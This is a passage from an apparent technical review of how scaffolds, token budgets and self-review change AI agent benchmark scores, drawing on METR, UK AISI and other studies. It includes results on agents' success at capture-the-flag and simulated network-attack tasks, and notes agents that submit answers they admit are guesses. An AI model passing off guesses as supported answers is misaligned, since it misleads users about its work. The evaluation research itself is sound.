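In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues do not present their figures as the most the models could achieve, and they list better elicitation and more inference compute among the ways to improve on their results. They are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, and an easier or harder set of tasks would shift all the horizons together. They argue that even if every measurement were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that can do many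 software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The effect of poor elicitation on the trend depends on which models were poorly elicited. If a better scaffold doubled every model's horizon, the doubling time would stay the same and models would reach each horizon one doubling time earlier, or 207 days on the paper's 2019–2025 trend. A sixfold increase would make the dates about a year and a half earlier. If the scaffold helped only newer models, horizons would also be growing faster than the measured trend. Opus 4.5's result in Claude Code shows no sign of this, but one model's result can't rule it out.

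### Harness comparisons on software repair

On SWE-bench Pro, the gap noted earlier between 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code is well outside sampling error if both scores cover the benchmark's 731 public tasks. It is still weaker evidence than METR's comparison, because the 55.4% is self-reported (Quesma, 2026) and the two runs may have differed in effort settings, budgets and web access.

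Zhang and colleagues found differences of a similar size in a controlled experiment, reported in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three harnesses of increasing complexity. The minimal harness did not compress the history, retry failed calls or check the agent's work. The most complete one did all three and could also return to an earlier state. Scores were 52% to 55% in the minimal harness and 60.5% to 65.5% in the most complete one. Each model gained 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same harness differed by at most 5 points. The differences between models were small partly because Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar coding scores.

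In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects on a larger set of tasks. They had repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, leaving 642. They ran three open-weight models, each at its highest reasoning setting, in three scaffolds. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

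| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The simplest scaffold, a bare command line, came within 2 points of the best one for every model. Inkling's scores varied most between scaffolds, by 7.5 points, but only because it did badly in Pi. For these models on these tasks, the bare command line understated performance at most slightly, at least compared with the two alternatives.

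This is partly because the scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to help. The 51 hardest tasks leave more room, and the simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, did about as well as the others there too. GLM-5.3 solved 43 of them in mini-swe-agent and 44 in each of the other two scaffolds, while Kimi K3 solved 45 in mini-swe-agent and 41 and 45 in the others. With so few tasks, though, this comparison could easily miss a gap of several points.

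The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. The agents had 50 minutes per task but no limit on turns or thinking tokens, so they could use more tokens in the less efficient scaffold.

Dan and colleagues also had to patch some of the tasks' system images before Pi and OpenCode would install on them. Without the patches, both scaffolds would have failed those tasks for reasons unrelated to the model, and the results might have looked like a large scaffold effect.

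### How far rankings survive a change of scaffold

A scaffold can understate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) used HAL's data to measure how often this happens. The study analysed 29,923 attempts at single tasks on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each effort setting as a separate model.

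Their inter-scaffold reliability estimates how well two randomly chosen scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. With a large number of tasks, it approaches

ρ = V_M / (V_M + V_MS),

where V_M is the variance between models after averaging over scaffolds, and V_MS is the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not appear in the formula because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

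The estimates run from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are very uncertain because most of the benchmarks have only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

CORE-Bench Hard therefore has the most stable rankings of the nine, even though Opus 4.1 fell from first to last among four Claude models on it. As with the variance shares on GAIA, this is probably because the models range widely in ability, since HAL's leaderboard for the benchmark includes some that score below 10%. The ranking can be reliable across all 34 models and still be unreliable among the best few, which people most want to compare.

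More tasks would do little to fix this. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks make the ranking depend less on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, but each model still runs in the same few scaffolds. If V_MS equals V_M and every model runs in two scaffolds, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. With six scaffolds, the limit is 0.86.

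Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, are much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A buyer who will use Opus 4.5 in Claude Code can rely on these rankings, but a researcher who wants to know whether Opus 4.5 is a better model than Opus 4.1 needs results from several scaffolds.

### Why some gaps are large and others close to zero

The gap depends less on how elaborate the better scaffold is than on whether the simpler one works properly with the model. METR's ReAct and mini-swe-agent are about as simple as scaffolds get, and more elaborate harnesses hardly improved on them. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found an empty data folder and fell back on figures and web searches. The other very large gaps involve HAL's generalist scaffold. On HAL's 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, according to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with the generalist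 scaffold and 68% with SWE-agent, and GPT-5 scored 12% and 46%.

Token and step budgets probably matter too. METR gave its agents millions of tokens, and Dan and colleagues set no token limit, so a model in a clumsy scaffold had time to recover from its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps and found gaps of 8.5 to 13 points, but their minimal harness also lacked retries, so the step limit may not be the main cause.

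The other main difference is in the tasks. CORE-Bench requires agents to get old research code running on a new machine despite broken packages and missing files, and a scaffold that handles such problems badly will fail many tasks. METR's tasks come in prepared environments and require less of this work. That could explain why Claude Code helped on CORE-Bench but not on METR's tasks, even if CORE-Agent had no particular defect.

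The existing results don't show whether CORE-Agent is defective or the CORE-Bench tasks are unusually demanding, because Claude Code is the only scaffold in which Opus 4.5 was run on both CORE-Bench and METR's tasks. Running the model on the original CORE-Bench tasks in METR's ReAct scaffold would test this directly. A score near 78% would suggest a fault in CORE-Agent, and a score near 42% would mean that a plain loop badly understates what the model can do on this kind of work.

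## Larger token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code on METR's tasks. AISI tested larger budgets on more models and kinds of task, and found that extra tokens help a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Most of the evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which uses one ReAct-style scaffold and lets each agent run far beyond the usual token limits.

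The central experiment tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, all at high reasoning effort. The agents could run commands and Python code on TerminalBench (command-line tasks), FrontierMath (advanced maths problems) and SWE-bench Pro. They had no tools on the other two benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks expert-level questions from many fields. HealthBench asks for replies to medical conversations, and a judge model scores the replies against criteria that doctors wrote.

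Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the agent learned after every submission whether its answer was correct (oracle feedback), and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. The researchers also reused earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, both run with oracle feedback. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These data bring the number of models to 12.

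### Three ways of letting an agent continue

The agents could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. These totals include the history that the model rereads at each call.

A large budget is of little use once the history no longer fits in the model's context window, so the scaffold also compacts it. When the history passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. The original instructions stay in the context, according to *Compaction*, AISI's documentation for this part of the software. The default prompt lists what the summary should cover: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and any other context worth keeping. In the shop example, the summary might keep Lena Ortiz's customer number and the two late parcels but leave out the list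 of deliveries. If the agent later needed a date from that list, it would have to look it up again.

Compaction also lets an agent take more steps with the same number of tokens. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to a context window that holds 200,000. Without compaction, the window is full after about 100 steps, by which time the agent has read about 10 million tokens. If a 10,000-token summary replaces the history whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, the agent can take roughly 150 steps before it has read 10 million tokens, and it can then continue because the window still has room.

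The agents could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each answer, they received a prompt to refine it or try a substantially different approach. To prevent pointless loops, a judge model ended the run when it found three or more consecutive answers to be equivalent.

### The score as a curve

The study reports a cumulative success curve, which gives the score at every budget t up to the cap:

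S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1[κᵢ ≤ t],

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the credit for run i (1 if any of its submissions was correct, otherwise 0), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that credit. The last term is 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. (HealthBench uses the best partial score.) A run that finds the answer after 3 million tokens is a failure at every budget below 3 million and a success from there on. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget, provided that the agents would have worked the same way with less to spend. The curve can never fall, because an agent that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one keeps its credit.

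To check whether a curve is still rising at the cap, the researchers calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where y is the score in percent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If the score rises from 58.5% at half the cap to 60% at the cap, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

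That threshold is very small for samples of this size. On SWE-bench Pro, each model has 500 runs per feedback condition (100 tasks with five runs each), so one more success adds 0.2 percentage points, and two late successes are enough to make a curve count as rising. On FrontierMath, which has only 12 tasks, one is enough. The label for a single model is therefore unreliable, but a benchmark on which every model's curve is still rising is better evidence.

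Evaluators often report the score at the plateau, as Kwa and colleagues did for METR's time horizons. METR (2026) points out that this number is not well defined if the score never levels off.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers reviewed 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. For TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro, they estimated the usual token budget from the point at which the usual time or turn limits would have stopped their own runs. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from the top of the usual range to the cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

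| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |

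On FrontierMath each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks, and gains varied widely between models. Some of these public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. The HLE gain is based on more tasks, but it drops to 8.3 points in the runs without oracle feedback.

TerminalBench's gain looks negligible only because the comparison starts close to the cap. Its score rose almost as much per tenfold increase in tokens as FrontierMath's. The starting point of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so an evaluator who follows the benchmark's limits stops most tasks much earlier. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% by 10 million on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro.

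AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. That fits the HealthBench results, where the agents had no tools and hardly gained. It fits less well with the results on HLE, where they also had no tools, and on SWE-bench Pro, where they could run code.

On SWE-bench Pro, the usual budget was already large, and nearly all the unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. With oracle feedback, only 0.3% of runs used up their 30 million tokens, so a higher cap could hardly have changed the score. A scaffold that made the agents try different approaches might still have raised it.

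### Which curves were still rising

All six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. Three of five were still improving on The Last Ones, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview at a high one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Opus 4 and GPT-5) levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On HLE without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving. The SWE-bench Pro curves show no clear pattern, which is unsurprising because two successes can decide whether a model counts as still improving or levelled off. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

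Cybersecurity tests provide the strongest evidence that common token budgets are too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the AI security company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same relationship, with no plateau, for seven models on two simulated networks.

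A single run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to give precise success rates and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It also notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by the cost per success, the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, falls as more succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost. But the success rate may still be rising at that budget, so testing there gives a looser lower bound on ability than testing with a larger one.

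### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher at the same budget because it solves tasks older models can't, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures these separately. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky single successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses. Apart from tasks solved only once, the overall score is reach multiplied by reliability. A model that reaches 50 of 100 tasks and solves them in 60% of runs scores about 30%.

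For each benchmark and each measure, the researchers fitted a regression:

y = a + b·g + c·π + d·g·π + error,

where g is the model's release date, rescaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart, and π is how easy the task is for the tested models. With both centred on their averages, b is the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The table gives b for reach and reliability in percentage points, and converts it into a ratio for tokens, which the regression measures on a logarithmic scale. An asterisk marks changes that the data can't distinguish from zero.

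| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | × 0.68* |
| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | × 0.25 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | × 0.67 |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | × 1.07* |
| HealthBench | +10 | +1* | × 0.51 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | +10 | × 0.81 |

The researchers conclude that the newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. This holds for most of the benchmarks, but on the capture-the-flag tasks the newest model also needed only about a quarter as many output tokens per success as the oldest. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, it needed about 40% as many.

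### Why a fixed budget may hide more as models improve

Harder tasks usually take more tokens, so a model that can solve them gains more from a large budget than a model that can't. For capture-the-flag and METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. This minimum rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

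Larger budgets also made time horizons much longer. For the best current models on the capture-the-flag tasks, AISI put the 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026.

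A budget twenty times as large raised the horizon about sevenfold. With an exponent of 1.0 or less, the horizon should have risen at least twentyfold if tokens had been the only limit, so the models probably failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons too.

Greater token efficiency has the opposite effect, because a model that needs a quarter of the tokens can do more within the old budget. A larger budget also can't raise scores much once a model solves most of a benchmark's hard tasks. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. That result is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at the same budget, unless the 2 hours comes from a fitted trend that those two models exceed.

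Once models began solving tasks, newer ones gained clearly more than older ones from each tenfold increase in token budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. The other three benchmarks showed little such trend. A fixed budget therefore understates a newer model's ability more than an older one's only while the benchmark still has tasks that the newer model would need a larger budget to solve.

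Training may also affect how much models gain from larger budgets. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some models improve with more compute only up to the most they used per task in training, while more recent ones keep improving beyond that point. This could explain why Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early on FrontierMath, but AISI's data don't include how much compute each model used per task in training.

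### One long attempt or several short ones

The same number of tokens can be used for one long run or several short ones. To compare them, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* splits a total budget B into k runs of B/k tokens and counts a task as solved if any run succeeds. The table gives the percentage solved at each benchmark's cap and the total budget at which ten runs start to do better than one.

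| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

On the three benchmarks with tools, splitting the token budget across several runs helped only when each run had between about half a million and three million tokens. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

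The comparison favours the short runs in two ways. First, the two sides have equal token budgets but don't always use the same amount. On HealthBench and HLE, nearly every unsolved single run stopped before the cap because the agent repeated itself, whereas ten separate runs could keep using tokens. Second, counting any success among ten runs assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer. Software tests can often do that for code, but many HLE questions have no such check.

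The large gain on HealthBench may also be partly noise. For this comparison, a reply counts as a success if the judge model gives it at least about 0.38, the median score. The judge's scores differed from the consensus of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24. These errors inflate the success rate when one success among ten replies is enough. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that is true only of an average. If every reply deserved 0.30 and the errors were independent and roughly normal, a single reply would pass 37% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 99% of the time. The actual errors cluster on particular questions, which makes the inflation smaller. HLE doesn't have this problem, because its judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

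Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied the same choice on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where every submission gets a numerical score. They ran four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They rated the best solution found within each token budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated d points higher wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

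On this scale, repeated independent attempts improve at a known rate. Among n + m attempts of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m). Setting the two probabilities equal gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(n/m).

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task. At first, several agents gained points faster than this within a single session, so continuing was a better use of tokens than starting again. At the largest budgets, all four agents gained more slowly.

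For Kimi K2.7 on one packing puzzle, that change came at 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted that the best way to divide 100 million tokens would be into three sessions, and this did best of the six splits they tried. It rated 264 points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, which corresponds to beating them about 82% and 89% of the time. Testing only one long session and ten short ones would have missed this better split. But the best split differs between tasks, and so far they can find it only by running long sessions on the task first.

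### In what sense the scores are lower bounds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* calls its results a conservative lower bound because the tests used one simple scaffold and the same three techniques throughout. The tests didn't tailor the scaffold to each benchmark, use a separate checker to guide the search, or mix long and parallel runs, and any of these might raise the scores.

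These results fairly describe what simple methods can achieve under the study's rules, but they are less reliable as a lower bound on what an agent would achieve by itself. The study's averages combine runs with and without oracle feedback, and agents in ordinary use often have nobody to tell them whether an answer is right. The curves also count a task as solved if any submission is correct, and counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

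Under the earlier definition of capability, the study's class of scaffolds includes some with a perfect checker. This is reasonable for capture-the-flag tasks, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, and for software with good tests. It is much less reasonable for HLE, because a user who could recognise the correct answer would often not need the agent.

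## Explicit self-correction, with and without outside feedback

In half the runs of AISI's main experiment, agents received a correctness signal called oracle feedback. Without it, an agent has to find its own mistakes.

A plain ReAct agent already corrects some of its own mistakes. When the shop agent passed a name to the order tool, the tool returned an error and the model looked up the customer number. But if the agent had miscounted the late parcels, no tool would have returned an error. To catch such mistakes, an evaluator can have the same model reread its answer and decide whether to change it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no new information. The reviewer can also be a separate critic, which is either another model or the same model with its own prompt and its own view of the run. Oracle feedback gives the agent more help than any of these,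 because it tells the agent whether it has finished, which the agent would normally have to work out.

### From Reflexion to reasoning models

Two methods from 2023 made explicit self-correction popular. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), after a failed attempt, an agent writes down what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), a model criticises its own draft and revises it.

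Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models could not improve their reasoning just by reviewing it. Accuracy fell on every benchmark in the study, according to *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). Outside feedback was more useful in work they cite, where models repaired code after seeing what happened when it ran, or checked answers with search engines and calculators. Huang and colleagues also asked researchers to compare methods that use a similar number of model calls, because the calls used for a review could have been used for another attempt.

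In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, five models without a reasoning mode reviewed their own answers. The reviews improved 233 answers and made 342 worse, a net loss of 2.1 points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported an error that did not exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually just repeated it (56.1%). Checking a solution in this field often takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem.

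Reasoning models do some of this checking in their chain of thought, which may leave fewer mistakes for a separate review to find. They may also be better at leaving right answers alone. The best sign of this is in AISI's coding runs, discussed below, where models from 2025 and 2026 kept their correct solutions when prompted to reconsider. The wording of the review prompt may matter too. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs the critic to assume neither that the answer is correct nor that it is wrong, and to reply "No errors found" if the reasoning holds up. Prompting a model only to find mistakes could encourage it to invent some.

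### When a review raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and a review then repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. The new accuracy is

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f.

If review fixes 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.10) and spoils 5% of right ones (h = 0.05), a model that starts at 30% accuracy rises to 35.5%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. The stronger model loses accuracy at the same rates because it starts with more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

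Setting p′ equal to p gives the accuracy at which the review has no effect:

p* = f / (f + h).

The break-even accuracy here is 66.7%, so a review helps models that start below that level and harms those that start above it. If f and h stayed the same, further reviews would bring every model closer to 66.7%, whether it started at 30% or 80%. In practice f would probably fall, because the early reviews would fix the easiest mistakes.

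In *MatSciBench*, review caused a net loss of 109 correct answers, or 2.1 points, which implies about 5,200 answers in total. If we assume, to show the scale, that half of them were right at first, review corrected about 9% of the wrong answers and made 13% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, review would have helped only models with an accuracy below about 41%. *MatSciBench* reports that the damage was smaller on harder questions, as the formula predicts.

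A stronger model should also be a better reviewer, with a higher f and a lower h. Review could therefore help a stronger model more or less than it helps a weak one, depending on whether accuracy or reviewing skill improves faster as models get stronger.

With oracle feedback, the agent can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because the run ends at the first correct answer. This makes h zero, so retries can only raise the score. But the agent can also succeed by guessing, since a yes-or-no question takes at most two tries. AISI left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for this reason.

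### Resubmission with and without oracle feedback

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two conditions on five benchmarks. The gain is the share of runs with any correct submission minus the share with a correct first submission. The last two columns show how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) | Submissions, without | Submissions, with |
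|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |

Oracle feedback clearly raised the chance of eventual success on HLE and SWE-bench Pro, but its effect on the other three benchmarks was not distinguishable from zero.

On HLE, the first submission was right in about 24% of runs. When it was wrong, the agents eventually found the right answer in about 12% of runs without feedback and about 33% with oracle feedback. On SWE-bench Pro, those shares were about 27% without feedback and about 34% with it. HLE agents have no tools, so they have little besides the scorer's feedback to help them detect a wrong answer, whereas SWE-bench Pro agents can find many of their mistakes by running the code.

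Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the agent working. Without it, 98% of HLE runs ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. Feedback probably kept some agents from settling on a wrong answer. It did not lead agents to the right answer sooner, since successful runs on HLE and SWE-bench Pro took slightly more submissions with feedback than without.

Newer models solved more HLE and TerminalBench tasks on the first try and tended to gain less from resubmission. This trend is weak, since it is based on only six models.

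### Why the runs without feedback still flatter the agent

Agents in the no-feedback condition had to judge their own work, but any correct submission earned credit regardless of that judgement. This rule sets h to zero in the formula, as oracle feedback does.

For the model that starts at 80%, with f = 0.10 and h = 0.05, one review lowers the share of correct final answers to 78%. But 82% of its runs contain a correct answer somewhere, so its score under the any-correct rule rises by two points. A user gets 78% accuracy unless they can recognise the right answer among those the agent submitted.

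When the researchers scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission instead, scores dropped most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Scores did not drop on SWE-bench Pro. This must refer to the last submission, because counting the first would remove the 12.7-point gain. Models found a correct solution and kept it, so the gain from unaided resubmission was real. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submitted answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

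Scoring the last answer may be slightly too harsh, because the scaffold prompted the agents to reconsider even their correct answers. In ordinary use, an agent would usually stop once it judged its answer good enough. For a benchmark without a checker, a fair rule is to score the answer the agent chooses when it decides it has finished.

### A critic and a context manager at three levels of model strength

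In a ReAct loop, the model that does the task also decides whether to carry out an action and whether the task is complete. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first decision to a critic and the second to a context manager.

The critic checks each proposed command before it runs. Depending on the benchmark, it checks syntax, safety or explicit task requirements, but not strategy. If it rejects the command, or approves it with a confidence below 0.7, the command doesn't run and the agent gets an explanation. After each command that does run, the context manager rewrites a short record of what the tool results have established, leaving out the agent's unverified reasoning. The context manager accepts a final answer only if this record supports it. In the shop example, it should reject the answer 2 until the record contains the actual delivery dates.

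Vohra and colleagues tested three agent models on 165 GAIA questions and 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. They also tested the critic and the context manager separately. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Benchmark | Agent model | ReAct | Critic only | Context manager only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
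| GAIA | Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| GAIA | Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0 | 43.6 | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.5 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The full system added 6.5 to 7 points for Qwen (the weakest of the three models), 4 to 5 for Sonnet, and almost nothing for Opus. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference between Qwen's gain and Opus's is much larger than sampling error. On GAIA, it is only about one and a half standard errors, and Sonnet's gain there could be noise.

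On GAIA, most of the gain came from the context manager, but with Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, it came from the critic, which rejected about a third of the commands when used alone. A malformed command would have returned an error anyway, and the experiment doesn't show why stopping it beforehand helped so much. With Qwen, the context manager alone lowered the score by 3.5 points. The manager rejected 93% of Qwen's final answers, but a judge model rated its record of the evidence as good in only 28% of sampled runs.

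Claude Haiku 4.5 was always the critic, and it was also the context manager for Qwen and Sonnet. Qwen therefore had outside review, so its gain doesn't show that it can correct itself. If Haiku is the stronger model on these tasks, part of the gain is due to Haiku and should not count towards Qwen's capability.

### A weak reviewer for a strong model

Opus was the only model that Vohra and colleagues tested with two different models as context manager. It scored 3 to 5 points lower on GAIA than in plain ReAct when Haiku managed its context, and 0.2 to 1.0 points higher when it managed its own.

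On SWE-bench Verified, with Haiku as context manager and a one-line rule for when a task is complete, Opus initially scored 4.7 points below ReAct. A prompt that required evidence from tests reduced the loss to 1.8 points. Letting the agent see 50 steps of its history instead of 25 reduced it to 1.1, and replacing Haiku with Opus reduced it to 0.3. Most of the loss therefore came from that particular reviewer, but an evaluator who had tested only the first configuration would have concluded that review harms strong models. However, the main results for Opus use the best of several configurations tried on the same tasks, so its near-zero gain is, if anything, overstated.

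Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold, in which the model rates its own answers, raised Opus 4.7's score on the harder GAIA questions by at least 14 points. It also replaced the browser with a search tool. DeReAct raised Opus 4.5's score by one point, which suggests that the rating step was not the main cause of the larger gain, though the models and the kind of review differ.

Review did improve how Opus reached its answers. According to a judge model, the evidence gathered fully supported the answer in 70% of DeReAct runs on GAIA, compared with 61% of ReAct runs. The share of runs in which the agent admitted guessing fell from 21% to 15%. Some guesses are right, so an agent that stops guessing can score a few points lower while becoming more trustworthy.

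The extra calls were expensive for weak models. On GAIA, the average cost of a Qwen run rose from $0.02 to $3.67 with review, partly because some runs continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. Sonnet in plain ReAct cost less, at $0.57 per run, and solved more questions (50.3%, compared with 41.4% for Qwen with review). Its median cost was also lower, at $0.13 compared with $0.35. Three plain Qwen attempts would cost about $0.06, and at least one of the three was right on 48% of the questions, although someone would have to pick out the right answer. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing methods at equal cost, and by that standard review was a poor way to improve Qwen on GAIA.

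### An evaluation step that hurt the weakest model

Adding review had the opposite pattern in *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection*. The paper compares ReAct with ReActEval, in which the same model evaluates each action after carrying it out. The points below cover all 16 easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Model | ReAct (of 63 points) | ReActEval (of 63 points) |
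|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 47 | 54 |
| o3 | 52 | 57 |

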